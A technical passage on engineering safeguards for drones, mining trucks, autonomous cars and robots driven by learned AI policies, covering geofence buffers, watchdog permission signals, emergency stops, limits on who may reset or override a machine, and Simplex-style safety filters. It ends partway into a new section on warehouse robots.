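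The share of a site that the buffer takes up depends on the site's size. In *Communication, Processing, and Exchange of Database Information for High Integrity Geo-fences*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues use the example of a farm field half a mile (805 metres) on each side. A 41-metre buffer takes up 19% of that field. On a square plot 100 metres wide, it would leave only a patch 18 metres across. At 5 m/s the same drone needs a buffer of less than 11 metres, so a geofence that lowers the speed limit as the drone nears the edge makes a small site usable.

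For an area that the drone must stay out of, such as an airport, the buffer lies on the outside.

### Wind, fixed wings and lost positioning

With a 5 m/s tailwind, a drone that flies at 15 m/s through the air moves over the ground at 20 m/s. The buffer then grows from 41 to 65 metres, even if the drone brakes as hard as in still air. It may brake less well, because a multirotor brakes by tilting its rotors against its direction of travel, and the wind pushes it forward towards the end of the stop.

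A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it has to turn away. The radius of its turn is v²/(g·tan φ), where v is its airspeed, g is 9.81 m/s² and φ is its bank angle. At 15 m/s and 30 degrees, the radius is 40 metres. If the drone heads straight for the boundary, it gets 40 metres closer before it is flying parallel to the boundary, so the buffer is 7.5 + 40 + 5, or about 52 metres. A 5 m/s wind towards the boundary raises this to 78 metres, because the wind keeps carrying the drone outwards during the turn. The calculation ignores the time the drone needs to roll into its bank. The drone also needs free space to the side, which it may not have in a narrow corner.

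A drone that loses satellite positioning can estimate its position from motion sensors for a short time, but a constant error of 0.1 m/s² in measured acceleration becomes a position error of 5 metres after ten seconds and 20 metres after twenty. The geofence should add this growing error to its safety buffer and start a landing before the total exceeds the remaining distance to the boundary.

Landing also takes time. During a ten-second descent in a 5 m/s wind, a drone that can't measure its drift may move 50 metres, which is further than the whole 41-metre buffer. A camera that measures movement over the ground can reduce the drift if the ground has enough light and texture.

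### Ending the flight

If the flight computer stops responding, a drone can't brake or land under control. A flight-termination system then ends the flight, usually by cutting power to the motors and sometimes by opening a parachute. The drone may be destroyed and may hit whatever is below, so termination is acceptable only as a last resort over ground that the operator keeps clear of people.

A drone keeps moving forward as it falls after the termination system cuts its power. If it was flying at 15 m/s at a height of 30 metres, it falls for 2.5 seconds and travels about 37 metres forward, assuming air resistance is small. With the half-second delay and the position error, the termination system has to act 50 metres before the boundary. Braking takes only 41 metres, but if the drone starts braking at that distance and the brakes fail, it is too late for termination to keep it inside. The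 controlled stop should therefore begin about 60 metres before the boundary. The termination system then repeatedly calculates where the drone would land if its power were cut at its current speed and height, and cuts the power if waiting any longer would let it land outside.

A parachute makes the impact much gentler but widens the area where the drone might land. A drone descending under a parachute at 5 m/s from 100 metres takes 20 seconds to reach the ground, and a 5 m/s wind carries it 100 metres sideways in that time.

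### NASA's independent unit

NASA developed a geofencing unit called Safeguard for small and medium-sized drones. Before a flight, the operator sets the areas the drone must stay inside or avoid, and limits on its speed and altitude. The unit enforces these independently of the autopilot (Dill, Young and Hayhurst, in *SAFEGUARD*). NASA chose a separate unit partly because of cost. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues found no affordable way to build a highly reliable small drone, so they asked whether a highly reliable, separate geofence would be good enough. The same reasoning applies when a learned policy flies the drone, because engineers can examine a small program that compares positions with a boundary far more thoroughly than a neural network.

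NASA tested Safeguard's software to Class B of its standards for spacecraft systems, according to Young, Dill and colleagues. The researchers also connected the hardware to a simulator, ran large numbers of simulated flights with random variations and flew the unit on several aircraft. In later work, NASA used Safeguard's signal to trigger a simple termination device and deliberately ended two drones' flights to study how wind and slowing propellers affect the fall. These tests support the method but don't establish how often the unit would fail in years of commercial use.

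Satellite positioning remains a weak point. Safeguard gets its position from a high-grade receiver for GPS, the US satellite-positioning system, according to Drone Below, a drone news site that summarises a NASA paper. MathWorks' *NASA's new technology paralyzes drones that enter restricted areas* claims instead that Safeguard overcomes the dependence on GPS. A second receiver helps if the first one breaks, but both can fail together if someone jams the signal.

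### DJI's change from blocking to warning

DJI, a Chinese manufacturer with about 90% of the consumer drone market by one estimate, relied for years on each drone's main computer to keep it out of restricted areas. The computer compared the drone's GPS position with a map of these areas, warned the pilot and stopped the drone from entering, as Fortune (2015) reported. Pilots with verified accounts could unlock some of the areas themselves.

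On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced the no-fly zones for most of its drones in the United States with "enhanced warning zones", and its apps now show data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator (DJI, 2025). It had made a similar change in the EU the year before. The no-fly zones had typically covered airports, military bases, nuclear power plants and prisons, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

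DJI argues that its system was always meant to educate pilots, and that regulators had more than a decade to make geofencing mandatory and chose not to. Regulators relied instead on training, automated flight approvals near airports and Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone much as a licence plate identifies a car. Tom's Guide's *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas* quotes an interview in which a DJI spokesperson said that the operator is responsible for following the rules. DJI also reports no evidence of increased risk in the EU.

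The main argument against removing the block is that Remote ID helps the police find a pilot but doesn't keep the drone out of restricted areas. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) points out that pilots can switch Remote ID off on drones under 250 grams, which also lost the block. One such drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires that January. The collision happened shortly before the change took effect, so it shows that the earlier system didn't prevent every dangerous flight, not that removing the block caused harm.

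The law leaves responsibility with the operator, as DJI says, but DJI's description of its old system as educational is incomplete. In 2015 it told Fortune that a drone would by default not enter or take off in sensitive areas. That block was a useful last barrier for a pilot who strayed into restricted airspace by mistake. An operator who lets a learned policy fly the drone can't rely on the new warnings and needs an enforced geofence from another source.

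### US and European drone rules

In the US, the FAA's Part 107 requires a pilot or a chain of observers to watch most commercial drones throughout the flight unless the operator has a waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, shortly before its deadline, as Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

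The FAA has also proposed a way for critical sites to close the airspace above them to unauthorised drones. The restriction would usually extend from the ground to 400 feet (122 metres) and stay within the site's property lines, according to sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026). The article accurately calls it a "virtual no trespassing sign", since a legal restriction doesn't physically stop a drone. An operator who programs the restriction as a geofence still has to put the buffer outside the property line.

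In the EU's open category, for low-risk flights without prior authorisation, the pilot normally keeps the drone in sight and within 120 metres of the ground. Member states designate zones that ban or restrict drones. Drones in classes C1 to C3 need a geo-awareness function, which warns the pilot of a possible breach but doesn't have to prevent it. In class C6, which covers some flights beyond the pilot's sight, the drone must be able to keep itself inside a programmed volume, and the pilot must have an independent means of ending the flight.

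The European Commission's drone security plan would improve the registration and identification of civilian drones, according to Outlook India's *EU Commission Chief Von der Leyen Calls For Joint Counter-Drone Response*. Like Remote ID, this would mainly help authorities find whoever is responsible.

### Autonomous areas in mines

Mines combine a digital boundary with control over who enters. ISO 17757, the standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, defines an autonomous operating zone as a designated area where machines are authorised to work autonomously. Australian regulators also use the concept. NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant Guideline* adopts this definition, and WorkSafe Western Australia (2025) has a code of practice for autonomous trucks, loaders, drills and dozers in mines and quarries.

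The geofence confines the trucks to the permitted area, and earth banks, gates and signs keep other people and vehicles from entering it. A driver who needs to enter asks the control room for permission. The driver's vehicle carries a unit that reports its position, so the control system can route the trucks around it. People who go in also carry a portable transmitter with a button that stops the autonomous machines within range.

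The transmitter is an emergency stop and, like a red button in a factory, it only helps if someone presses it in time. A truck at 40 km/h that takes one second to respond and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 42 metres to stop. If the person needs two seconds to notice the truck and press the button, it travels another 22 metres. Entry control therefore has to be the main protection, with the transmitter as a backup for situations that the control system has missed.

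At a mine in Western Australia, an autonomous truck collided with a water cart driven by a person, although both vehicles were allowed in the area. The collision badly damaged the truck and slightly injured the driver. The water cart had a display of the trucks' planned paths, but its driver didn't know what the truck was about to do. PACE Today reports that the mine had also poorly managed changes to the roads in its control system. A geofence can't prevent such a collision, because neither vehicle crosses the outer boundary. The trucks also need obstacle detection, and the mine has to tell drivers about a new road before the trucks start to use it.

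### Keeping self-driving cars away from an emergency

A self-driving car has a permanent boundary and may get temporary ones. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to put cars into service to declare where and under what conditions they can drive, and to certify that they are incapable of driving autonomously outside the declared area.

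A stored map can't include a fire that started ten minutes ago. For such cases, California has introduced the emergency geofencing message, which directs driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. Since 1 July 2026, police, firefighters and emergency dispatchers have been able to send one to a company under the state's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw publishes. The procedure has these steps:

1. The official identifies the area by address, intersection or coordinates and sets how long the restriction will last at first.
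2. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
3. The official can extend the restriction if the emergency lasts longer.

A separate rule covers cars that are already in the way. The company must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and its staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let an official move it. Both time limits are in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

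The two-minute limit applies to issuing the order, not to clearing the area. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so a car near the scene may arrive before it receives the order. It therefore still has to detect fire engines, hoses and people with its own sensors.

An earlier draft from the California DMV (2025) was stricter and prohibited autonomous driving in the area until the public agency released it. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), companies objected that this went beyond the statute, and the department agreed. Its public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still describes a strict ban, under which cars may not enter the area, those inside must leave, and violations can lead to the restriction or suspension of a company's permit. The adopted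 text is clearer about what a company must do than about when all cars must have left the area.

### How geofences fail

A geofence that works correctly can still enforce the wrong boundary if its map is outdated. A new construction site, a moved mine road or a temporary flight restriction won't appear on the map until someone updates it. The machine should check its map's date before each trip and not start if the map is too old. Mistakes in the coordinates are just as serious. Rounding a latitude to three decimal places can move a boundary by 56 metres, which is more than the 41-metre buffer. Walking or driving the boundary with a separate receiver before the first trip will reveal most of these mistakes.

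A geofence can fail because of a wrong position as well as a wrong map. Tall buildings reflect satellite signals, so a receiver in a city street may calculate a position on the next street. If the geofence uses the same receiver as the autopilot, both have the same error. Comparing the position with wheel sensors, cameras or a second type of receiver can reveal a sudden jump, but a slow drift is harder to detect.

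A geofence can also trap a machine somewhere dangerous. Suppose an official closes an area while a self-driving car is inside. If the software forbids all driving there, the car stops in the street and may block a fire engine. California's wording, "leave or avoid", allows the car to drive out. Similarly, if a new zone appears around a drone and the flight computer rejects every movement inside it, the drone hovers until its battery runs low and then has to land in the zone.

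The geofence should let a machine leave a forbidden area by a safe route at limited speed. The designer also has to check what lies just inside every part of the boundary. If a car's permitted area ends ten metres beyond a railway crossing, the car will stop on the tracks if it keeps a 15-metre buffer. The designer can prevent this by moving the boundary to before the crossing or by choosing in advance where the car will pull over.

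## Letting the machine run only while permission lasts

A geofence limits where a machine can go, but a machine inside its boundary may keep moving after everyone responsible for it has lost contact. Engineers prevent this by making movement depend on a permission that a person or device must keep renewing. If the renewals stop for any reason, the machine goes to its safe state.

A machine that needs a continuous permission signal to run stops when it loses the signal, whereas a machine that runs until it receives a stop command keeps going if the command never arrives. Suppose a forklift cuts the cable between an emergency stop button and a robot. If pressing the button sends a stop command, the robot keeps working, and nobody discovers the damage until someone presses the button in an emergency. If the cable carries a permission signal, the robot stops as soon as the cable breaks. A loose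 plug or a weak radio link can also interrupt the permission signal and stop the robot, so designers have to keep nuisance stops rare without delaying necessary ones.

### Switches that a person holds

The simplest way to give this permission is with a three-position enabling switch, which maintenance workers hold and which stops the robot if they let go or squeeze hard. *Operation of enabling switches*, a manufacturer's manual, quotes the US robot standard ANSI/RIA R15.06, which refers to tests in which people in an emergency either let go or squeezed hard. Most of these switches are in hand-held robot controllers, but IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* also recommends them for other machines that must stop to be safe.

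The international standard for these switches (IEC, 2020) separates permission to run from the command to start. Holding the switch only allows a separate start control to work, so a worker who squeezes the controller doesn't set the arm moving. Releasing the switch stops the machine and blocks a new start. When a hand relaxes after a hard squeeze, the switch passes through its middle position again, so its contacts should stay open until the worker has let go completely.

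Engineers often stand beside the arm when they try out a new learned policy. At 250 mm/s, the arm travels up to 35 centimetres if the engineer takes one second to react to a strange movement and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, so the engineer still has to keep a distance. A second person in the cell needs their own switch, and the robot should move only while both people hold theirs.

### A periodic signal and a watchdog

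When a robot works alone, with nobody holding a switch, a device sends it a short message at fixed intervals. Each message restarts a watchdog timer in the robot. If the timer reaches zero, it triggers a stop.

The signal can come from a supervisor's station, a safety controller or the computer that runs the learned policy. If a separate background program on the policy's computer sends the signal, it may keep sending after the policy has frozen. The computer should send each message only after it has processed a new camera image and computed a new action chunk. The signal then shows that the policy is on time, but its commands could still be harmful, so the robot also needs checks on individual commands. The watchdog should run on separate hardware close to the motors, where a crash of the policy's computer can't disable it.

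When the signal returns, the machine must stay stopped. In *Cableless control of machinery*, a guideline from the Dutch industry association FME, Bastiaans, van Leeuwen and Nagtegaal (2024) write that a restored connection must not start the machine, move it to its initial position or reset an earlier stop. The guideline doesn't cover autonomous machines, but these rules matter at least as much for a robot with nobody beside it. The robot's low-level controller should also delete the rest of the current action chunk, because the policy computed it from an image taken before the stop.

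### How long the watchdog should wait

A short countdown limits how long the machine can move without permission, but it also causes more nuisance stops when messages are lost. Suppose a radio link carries a message every 20 milliseconds, or 180,000 an hour, and loses 1% of them independently. The chance of losing three given messages in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, so a countdown that runs out after three straight losses would cause about 0.18 stops an hour.

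| The watchdog stops the robot after | Time without a message | Nuisance stops per hour | Average interval | Distance a person walks in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two losses in a row | 40 ms | 18 | 3 minutes | 64 mm |
| Three losses in a row | 60 ms | 0.18 | 5.6 hours | 96 mm |
| Four losses in a row | 80 ms | 0.0018 | 23 days | 128 mm |

Waiting for a fourth loss before stopping makes nuisance stops a hundred times rarer. With 50 robots, they fall from nine an hour to one every 11 hours. In the extra 20 milliseconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s advances 32 mm, and a robot moving towards them at 1.5 m/s covers another 30 mm. Most sites have room for the additional six centimetres.

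The calculation fails when losses come in bursts, which is common with radio. A robot that passes behind a metal shelf or switches access points may lose several messages in a row. Suppose the link still loses 1% of its messages on average, but after each loss the next message has a 50% chance of failing too. Three losses in a row then occur about 225 times an hour, and four in a row about 112 times. Waiting for a fourth loss before stopping now only halves the number of stops, and the robot still stops too often to be useful.

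The designer therefore learns very little from a low average loss rate. If the link drops out once an hour for 110 milliseconds and otherwise works perfectly, it loses about 0.003% of its messages, but every dropout stops the robot. The designer should drive the robot along its real routes for several days and record the length of each gap. Another antenna or a second radio link on a different frequency can shorten the gaps.

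Lengthening the countdown also helps, if the separation distance allows it. Bastiaans and colleagues report that EN 62745, the European standard for wireless machine control, recommends a countdown of at most 0.5 seconds. A robot whose own scanner stops it for people can tolerate such a delay better than one that depends on the radio link for its protective stop.

Frequent nuisance stops are also dangerous. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) warns that they may tempt production staff to manipulate or remove the safety function.

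### Safety messages over an ordinary network

Factories used to run separate wires for safety signals because engineers didn't trust ordinary networks with them. PROFIsafe, a protocol that first appeared in 1999, lets safety messages share a cable or radio link with all other traffic. It treats the network as a "black channel", which means it doesn't rely on the network's own error detection. The two ends of the connection, such as a safety controller and a motor drive, do all the checking.

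| What happens to the message | How the receiver detects it |
|---|---|
| It gets lost or arrives late | The watchdog runs out |
| It arrives twice or out of order | It doesn't carry the next expected number, so it doesn't restart the watchdog |
| Interference changes its content | The checksum doesn't match |
| It reaches the wrong device | The code name of the connection doesn't match |

The sender and receiver generate the same sequence of numbers, starting from a value that depends on the connection's code name, and the sender never transmits these numbers. Instead, it includes the current number when it calculates the checksum, a short value derived from the whole message. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own number, and the two results differ if the message is old or has changed on the way. The numbers are 32 bits long because network switches can store old messages and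 release them later. With a signal that only alternated between 0 and 1, an old message would look new half the time.

After a communication error, the receiver normally replaces the incoming values with zeros, which switch the motors off. Where switching off isn't safe, as with a burner's ventilator, a separate flag selects another safe state. The machine usually resumes normal operation only after a person acknowledges the error.

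PROFIBUS & PROFINET International puts the protocol's share of dangerous failures below one in a billion per hour, or 1% of what performance level e allows for the whole safety function. That figure assumes a 32-bit checksum, but Control Design's *ProfiSafe* and an ABB drive manual both give 24 bits. A randomly scrambled message has about a one in 4 billion chance of passing a 32-bit check and a one in 17 million chance of passing a 24-bit check, so engineers should find out which version their devices use. The protocol protects messages only as they travel between devices, so it won't catch a scanner that fails to detect a person and sends a valid "area clear" message.

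The separation distance should also account for the watchdog time. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International adds up the longest normal delay of every stage, then assumes that one stage fails at the worst moment and its watchdog has to detect the failure. If the stages add up to 100 milliseconds, of which the radio link takes 20, and the link's watchdog times out after 80, the response time is 160 milliseconds. A person walks 26 centimetres in that time, compared with 16 in 100 milliseconds.

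### Permission for a single task or area

A supervisor can also permit one job, one area or one trip for a limited time. Suppose a hospital delivery robot asks to use a 40-metre corridor. At 1.5 m/s the trip takes 27 seconds, so the control system grants it 45 seconds. If a bed is blocking the corridor, the robot has to ask for more time or take its approved exit, such as driving to the nearest bay. If reaching the bay takes ten seconds, the robot must set off while it still has at least ten seconds of permission left.

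The robot should start its countdown when it sends the request, not when the answer arrives. Otherwise, if the network delayed the answer by a minute, the robot would still get 45 seconds in a corridor that someone else may be using by then.

A robot with these permissions still needs the periodic signal. Without it, if the supervisor changes their mind after five seconds and the message fails to get through, the robot can keep driving for another 40 seconds. The periodic signal deals with lost contact within a fraction of a second, while the time limit prevents an old job from continuing indefinitely when the connection is working.

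*Secured Action Authorization for Industrial Mobile Robots* (Haas, Ulz and Steger, 2018) proposed giving a robot permission for one action at a time. The robot's central computer first checks whether a command makes sense. Before the robot picks up a product, for instance, its gripper must be empty, its wheels must be still and its camera must have detected the product. A tamper-resistant chip then calculates a ticket from the command, a secret key and a counter. A second chip in the gripper repeats the calculation and allows the movement if the results match. Both counters then advance, so nobody can reuse the ticket.

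This design limits what an intruder on the robot's internal network can do, but it has weaknesses as a safety measure. A ticket expires when the gripper uses it, not after a set time, so a late ticket may still be valid. The chips are also slow, so the gripper verifies only a random share of the tickets for plausible commands, and some forged commands could pass. If the permission protects people, the receiver should verify every ticket and reject those that are too old.

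### Wireless emergency stops

A wireless emergency stop should let the machine run only while it receives a valid "run" message from the hand-held unit. The unit sends this message continually, and pressing the button changes or ends it. The machine also stops if the unit's battery dies or the worker walks out of range with it. A warning before the battery runs out gives the worker time to end the task properly.

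Wireless products can reach performance level e, the highest. *Dold Launches RE 6900 Wireless Safety System for Industrial Cells* describes one that combines an emergency stop with an enabling switch at that level. For cranes, the stop must take effect within 550 milliseconds of the command, according to DGUV Test's *Principles of testing and certification of wireless control equipment* (2020). A crane travelling at 1 m/s covers 55 centimetres in that time before it begins to brake.

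Someone reaching for a portable emergency stop button may grab one that is switched off or belongs to another machine. ISO 13850 therefore requires at least one permanent emergency stop on the machine, and a way to tell active portable units from inactive ones, such as a button that lights up only while it works. If the user of a wireless button can't see the whole area it controls, resetting the stop requires both unlocking that button and pressing a fixed reset button at the machine. An ordinary phone or tablet can request a normal stop, but Bastiaans and colleagues accept it as an emergency stop only with additional hardware and verification of its signals.

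Mint's *All alone with a robot* describes a humanoid at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing that lost its remote connection, fell on its back and kept jerking. Staff had to hold it down to switch it off. Whatever caused the fall, the people nearby needed a way to stop the robot without touching it.

### Withdrawn permission, faults and hazards

Gill-Lakhowal points out that an action can be safe and still unauthorised. Suppose a warehouse cancels a delivery, but the robot keeps carrying the box down an empty aisle. No safety sensor reacts, because nobody is in danger. Only the loss of permission can end the trip. Unlike many faults and hazards, that loss leaves the robot time for an approved exit.

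| Reason for stopping | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone withdraws permission | A supervisor needs the aisle | Take the approved exit, then stand still |
| The signal disappears | A metal shelf blocks the radio | Depends on what the signal was for |
| A part of the machine fails | A joint sensor gives impossible readings | Use the shortest stop that doesn't need the failed part |
| A sensor detects a hazard | A person steps through a light curtain | Protective stop at once |

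A lost signal is the difficult case because the robot can't determine the cause. The supervisor's computer may have crashed, or the building may be on fire. If the signal carried only a supervisor's consent and the robot's own scanner still works, the robot can set its load down before stopping. If the signal came from cameras that watch for people around a corner, the robot can no longer detect anyone there and should stop at once.

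The control system should record the reason for each stop. ABB's drive module, for example, reports a watchdog timeout, a checksum error and a device fault separately, so a technician can tell a weak radio link from a broken drive. If several reasons occur together, the machine should act on the most urgent one. If a person steps in front of a robot on its way to a bay, the robot has to make a protective stop, even though it hasn't completed its exit.

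### Withdrawing permission at random

The random-withdrawal test that Gill-Lakhowal recommends could work like this for the arm that pours hot water:

1. The engineers write down the approved exit for each phase, with its longest duration and final position.
2. They fill the kettle with cold water and keep people out of reach.
3. A test device, separate from the learned policy, picks a random moment in the task and ends the permission. In some runs it sends a withdrawal message and in others it cuts the radio signal.
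4. Sensors record when the signal ended, when the motors reacted and where the arm and the water ended up.
5. The engineers compare the recording with the approved exit for the phase the arm was in.
6. The test device restores the signal. If the arm moves without a new start command, the run counts as a failure.

Reaction time matters as much as the final position. DGUV Test measures the time from when transmission is interrupted to the stop command, and Gill-Lakhowal wants companies to document how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the actuator.

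A few successful runs are weak evidence that the arm always responds correctly when permission is withdrawn. Suppose it responds wrongly during only 0.2 seconds of a 20-second task, perhaps between two phases. If each run withdraws permission at a random moment, it has a 1% chance of hitting that window. The chance of hitting it at least once is 63% in 100 runs and 95% in 300. Engineers can save time by adding runs aimed at each change of phase, but they should keep the random ones, because a learned policy may pause or repeat a movement at a point where nobody expected a change.

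### Who may start, reset, update or override

Anyone should be able to stop a machine, whereas restoring its permission needs more care. A sensible division looks like this:

| Action | Who may do it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone | None |
| Reset | Someone who has checked the area | From outside, with a view of the whole area |
| Start | An authorised operator | After the reset, with a separate command |
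| Update software | A maintenance engineer | With the machine stopped, followed by tests of the affected safeguards |
| Override a safeguard | A named specialist on site | At reduced speed, with an enabling switch, until a set time |

The learned policy belongs only in the first of these rows. It may request a stop, but it should not be able to reset one, extend its own permission or change a safety setting. Otherwise it could misunderstand a sentence such as "carry on, the gate is fine" and override a safeguard.

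Bastiaans and colleagues distinguish starting a machine from starting a movement. An operator first starts the system at a fixed panel, and a wireless device may then start and stop individual movements. Only one such device may have control at a time, so that two people can't give conflicting commands.

Anyone who presses a button on the wall has to be in the building and can usually see the machine. The sender of a remote command may be elsewhere and unable to see the machine, which therefore has to verify who sent the command, whether it was meant for this machine and whether it is new. PROFIsafe's checksum and code name can't do this alone, because they detect accidental errors and an intruder could imitate them. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International therefore requires its safety networks to be inside protected zones, with guarded gateways to any open network.

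Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework* warns that an intruder might use remote access to disable safety functions. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* calls for hardware limits and mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI. If nobody can change a speed limit over the network, an intruder can't remove it with a stolen password. Authentication doesn't help against a blocked radio signal, but the machine enters its safe state when the signal stops. The site loses working time but stays protected.

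Safety rules are also starting to cover security. The EU's Machinery Regulation makes "protection against corruption" a safety requirement, according to Festo's *Why the Regulation Matters*, and IEC's (2025) draft revision of the wireless-control standard requires cybersecurity provisions.

Updates deserve the same caution as overrides. Automation World's *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust* argues that a manufacturer should judge an update by its effect on existing safeguards as well as by its expected benefits. A new version of the learned policy needs less retesting if the safety functions were designed to handle the worst command it could give. If the update raises the robot's top speed or changes a scanner's detection field, the separation distance has to be recalculated and retested.

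### Stopping one machine or the whole site

Someone who sees a person trapped between two robots may not know which one to stop. A site-wide stop button removes that decision. It is also the better choice if an intruder may control several machines or a faulty update has reached the whole fleet.

But stopping every robot at once can leave some in doorways or with loads in the air, and somebody has to check each one before it restarts. At two minutes per robot, one person needs 100 minutes to check a fleet of 50. Workers who expect that delay may hesitate to press the stop button. The delay is also why one robot's lost signal shouldn't stop the others. If it did, nuisance stops in a fleet of 50 would stop the whole site every 11 hours, even with the four-loss watchdog.

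Stopping only one machine avoids most of this disruption, but a supervisor can choose the wrong robot from a list on a screen. A stop button on the robot prevents that mistake, provided someone can reach it safely.

Most large sites probably work best when split into zones, each small enough that a person at its stop button can see all of it. Conductix-Wampfler, a supplier of equipment for mobile machines, installs one radio transmitter per zone, each on its own channel, and a robot changes channel as it moves to the next zone. During the change, the robot should stop if it has no valid signal from either zone. If an arm in one zone can hit someone in the next, the stop buttons in both zones must stop it.

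## Checking the AI's commands before they reach the motors

Even when a machine has valid permission to move and its learned policy sends commands on time over a working connection, those commands can steer an arm into someone's elbow. Engineers therefore put a safety layer between the policy and the motors. This layer passes each command on, changes it or replaces it with a stop.

The safety layer can be much simpler than the policy because it doesn't have to do the task. A program that keeps a gripper away from a glass needs the positions of both and the gripper's speed, but not a method for washing the glass.

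### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, a control architecture from the 1990s, is the standard form of this arrangement. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies it to deep learning. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, in this case the learned policy
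- a simple backup controller that brings the machine out of danger
- a monitor that switches from the first to the second when necessary

Engineers certify the monitor and the backup in advance and leave the high-performance controller uncertified, as described in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). The backup can be less capable than the high-performance controller. On a mobile robot, for example, it might only brake in a straight line.

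The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. If a robot half a metre from a wall brakes at 2 m/s², it can stop in time from 0.5 m/s, which takes 6 centimetres, but not from 2 m/s, which takes a metre. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. Because the monitor checks at intervals, it also needs a margin for how far the machine can move between two checks. At 1.5 m/s and 20 checks a second, that is 7.5 centimetres.

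In the original design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues added a way to return control to a neural network and retrain it while the system runs. Returning control suits a robot that has slowed down for a narrow passage, but not one that has made a protective stop.

A second copy of the learned policy is a poor monitor because both copies can make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

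### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In autumn 2014, the US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighter jets with a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Its monitor supervises a human pilot rather than an AI. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot over the Arizona desert in May 2016.

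The student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover, and a cockpit warning sounded, but he couldn't respond. During the third order, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, it would have hit the ground in little more than three seconds.

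This rescue shows that an automatic override can work when supervision and warnings both fail, but not how often Auto GCAS would miss a collision or intervene unnecessarily. Avoiding the ground is also easier than protecting people from a robot arm, because the ground doesn't move and an aircraft at altitude can reliably escape by climbing. An arm between a person and a wall may have no safe direction to move.

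Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex controller doesn't make the safety layer harder to verify, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller. Suppose a safety layer fails to correct one dangerous command in 10,000. If the controller issues one such command an hour, a dangerous command gets through every 10,000 hours on average. If it issues one a minute, one gets through about every 167 hours.

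### Fixed limits on speed, torque and workspace

The simplest safety layer clamps commands, reducing any that exceed a fixed limit to that limit. If the policy commands a joint to turn at 2 radians per second and the limit is 1, the safety layer sends 1 to the motor.

Clamping each joint separately can change the direction of the movement. Suppose the policy commands 2.0 radians per second at the shoulder and 0.5 at the elbow. With a limit of 1.0 on each joint, the shoulder slows to half its commanded speed while the elbow's speed stays the same, so the hand leaves the planned path. Halving both commands, to 1.0 and 0.25, keeps the direction.

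A torque limit restricts how hard a joint can push, but it must leave enough torque to hold the load. An arm holding 5 kg at 0.6 metres from the joint needs about 29 N·m for the load alone, so a limit of 25 N·m would let it sag. A workspace limit keeps the arm inside a set volume. The arm has to start braking before it reaches the edge, as with a geofence, and the check must include the elbow as well as the hand.

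Fixed limits use sensors in the joints, not cameras, to measure position and speed, so a misread image can't change them. But a single speed limit has to cover every situation. A limit of 0.5 m/s is unnecessarily low for a gripper in an empty cell and too high when a person's hand is 5 centimetres away.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function adjusts the limit to the situation. The engineer defines a function h(x) of the machine's state x, which includes its position and often its speed. The safe set contains all states with h(x) ≥ 0. For a gripper near a glass, h could be the distance between them minus a 2-centimetre margin.

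Checking only whether h is still positive would be too late, so the method also limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

The constant γ (gamma) sets how cautious the filter is. With γ at 2 per second, the gripper may approach the glass at up to 20 cm/s when h is 10 cm and up to 10 cm/s when h is 5 cm. When h reaches zero, the gripper may move no closer.

The safety filter then chooses the command u that satisfies this condition and differs least from the policy's command:

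minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

Suppose the policy commands the gripper to move at 0.4 m/s towards the glass and 0.3 m/s sideways, and h is 5 centimetres. The filter reduces the speed towards the glass to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone, so the gripper slides past the glass. If the original command satisfies the condition, the filter doesn't change it.

The engineer has to choose γ to suit the brakes, because the machine must decelerate at γ times its speed to follow the falling speed limit. A mobile robot moving at 1.2 m/s with γ set to 2 per second would have to brake at 2.4 m/s². If it can brake at only 1.6 m/s², γ can be at most 1.33 per second, and the filter must start slowing the robot when h is 0.9 metres instead of 0.6.

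If the machine starts in the safe set, has exact measurements, follows its commands exactly, and always has a command available that satisfies the condition, then h never becomes negative. Each of these assumptions can fail on a real robot.

### A warehouse robot with too little clear floor

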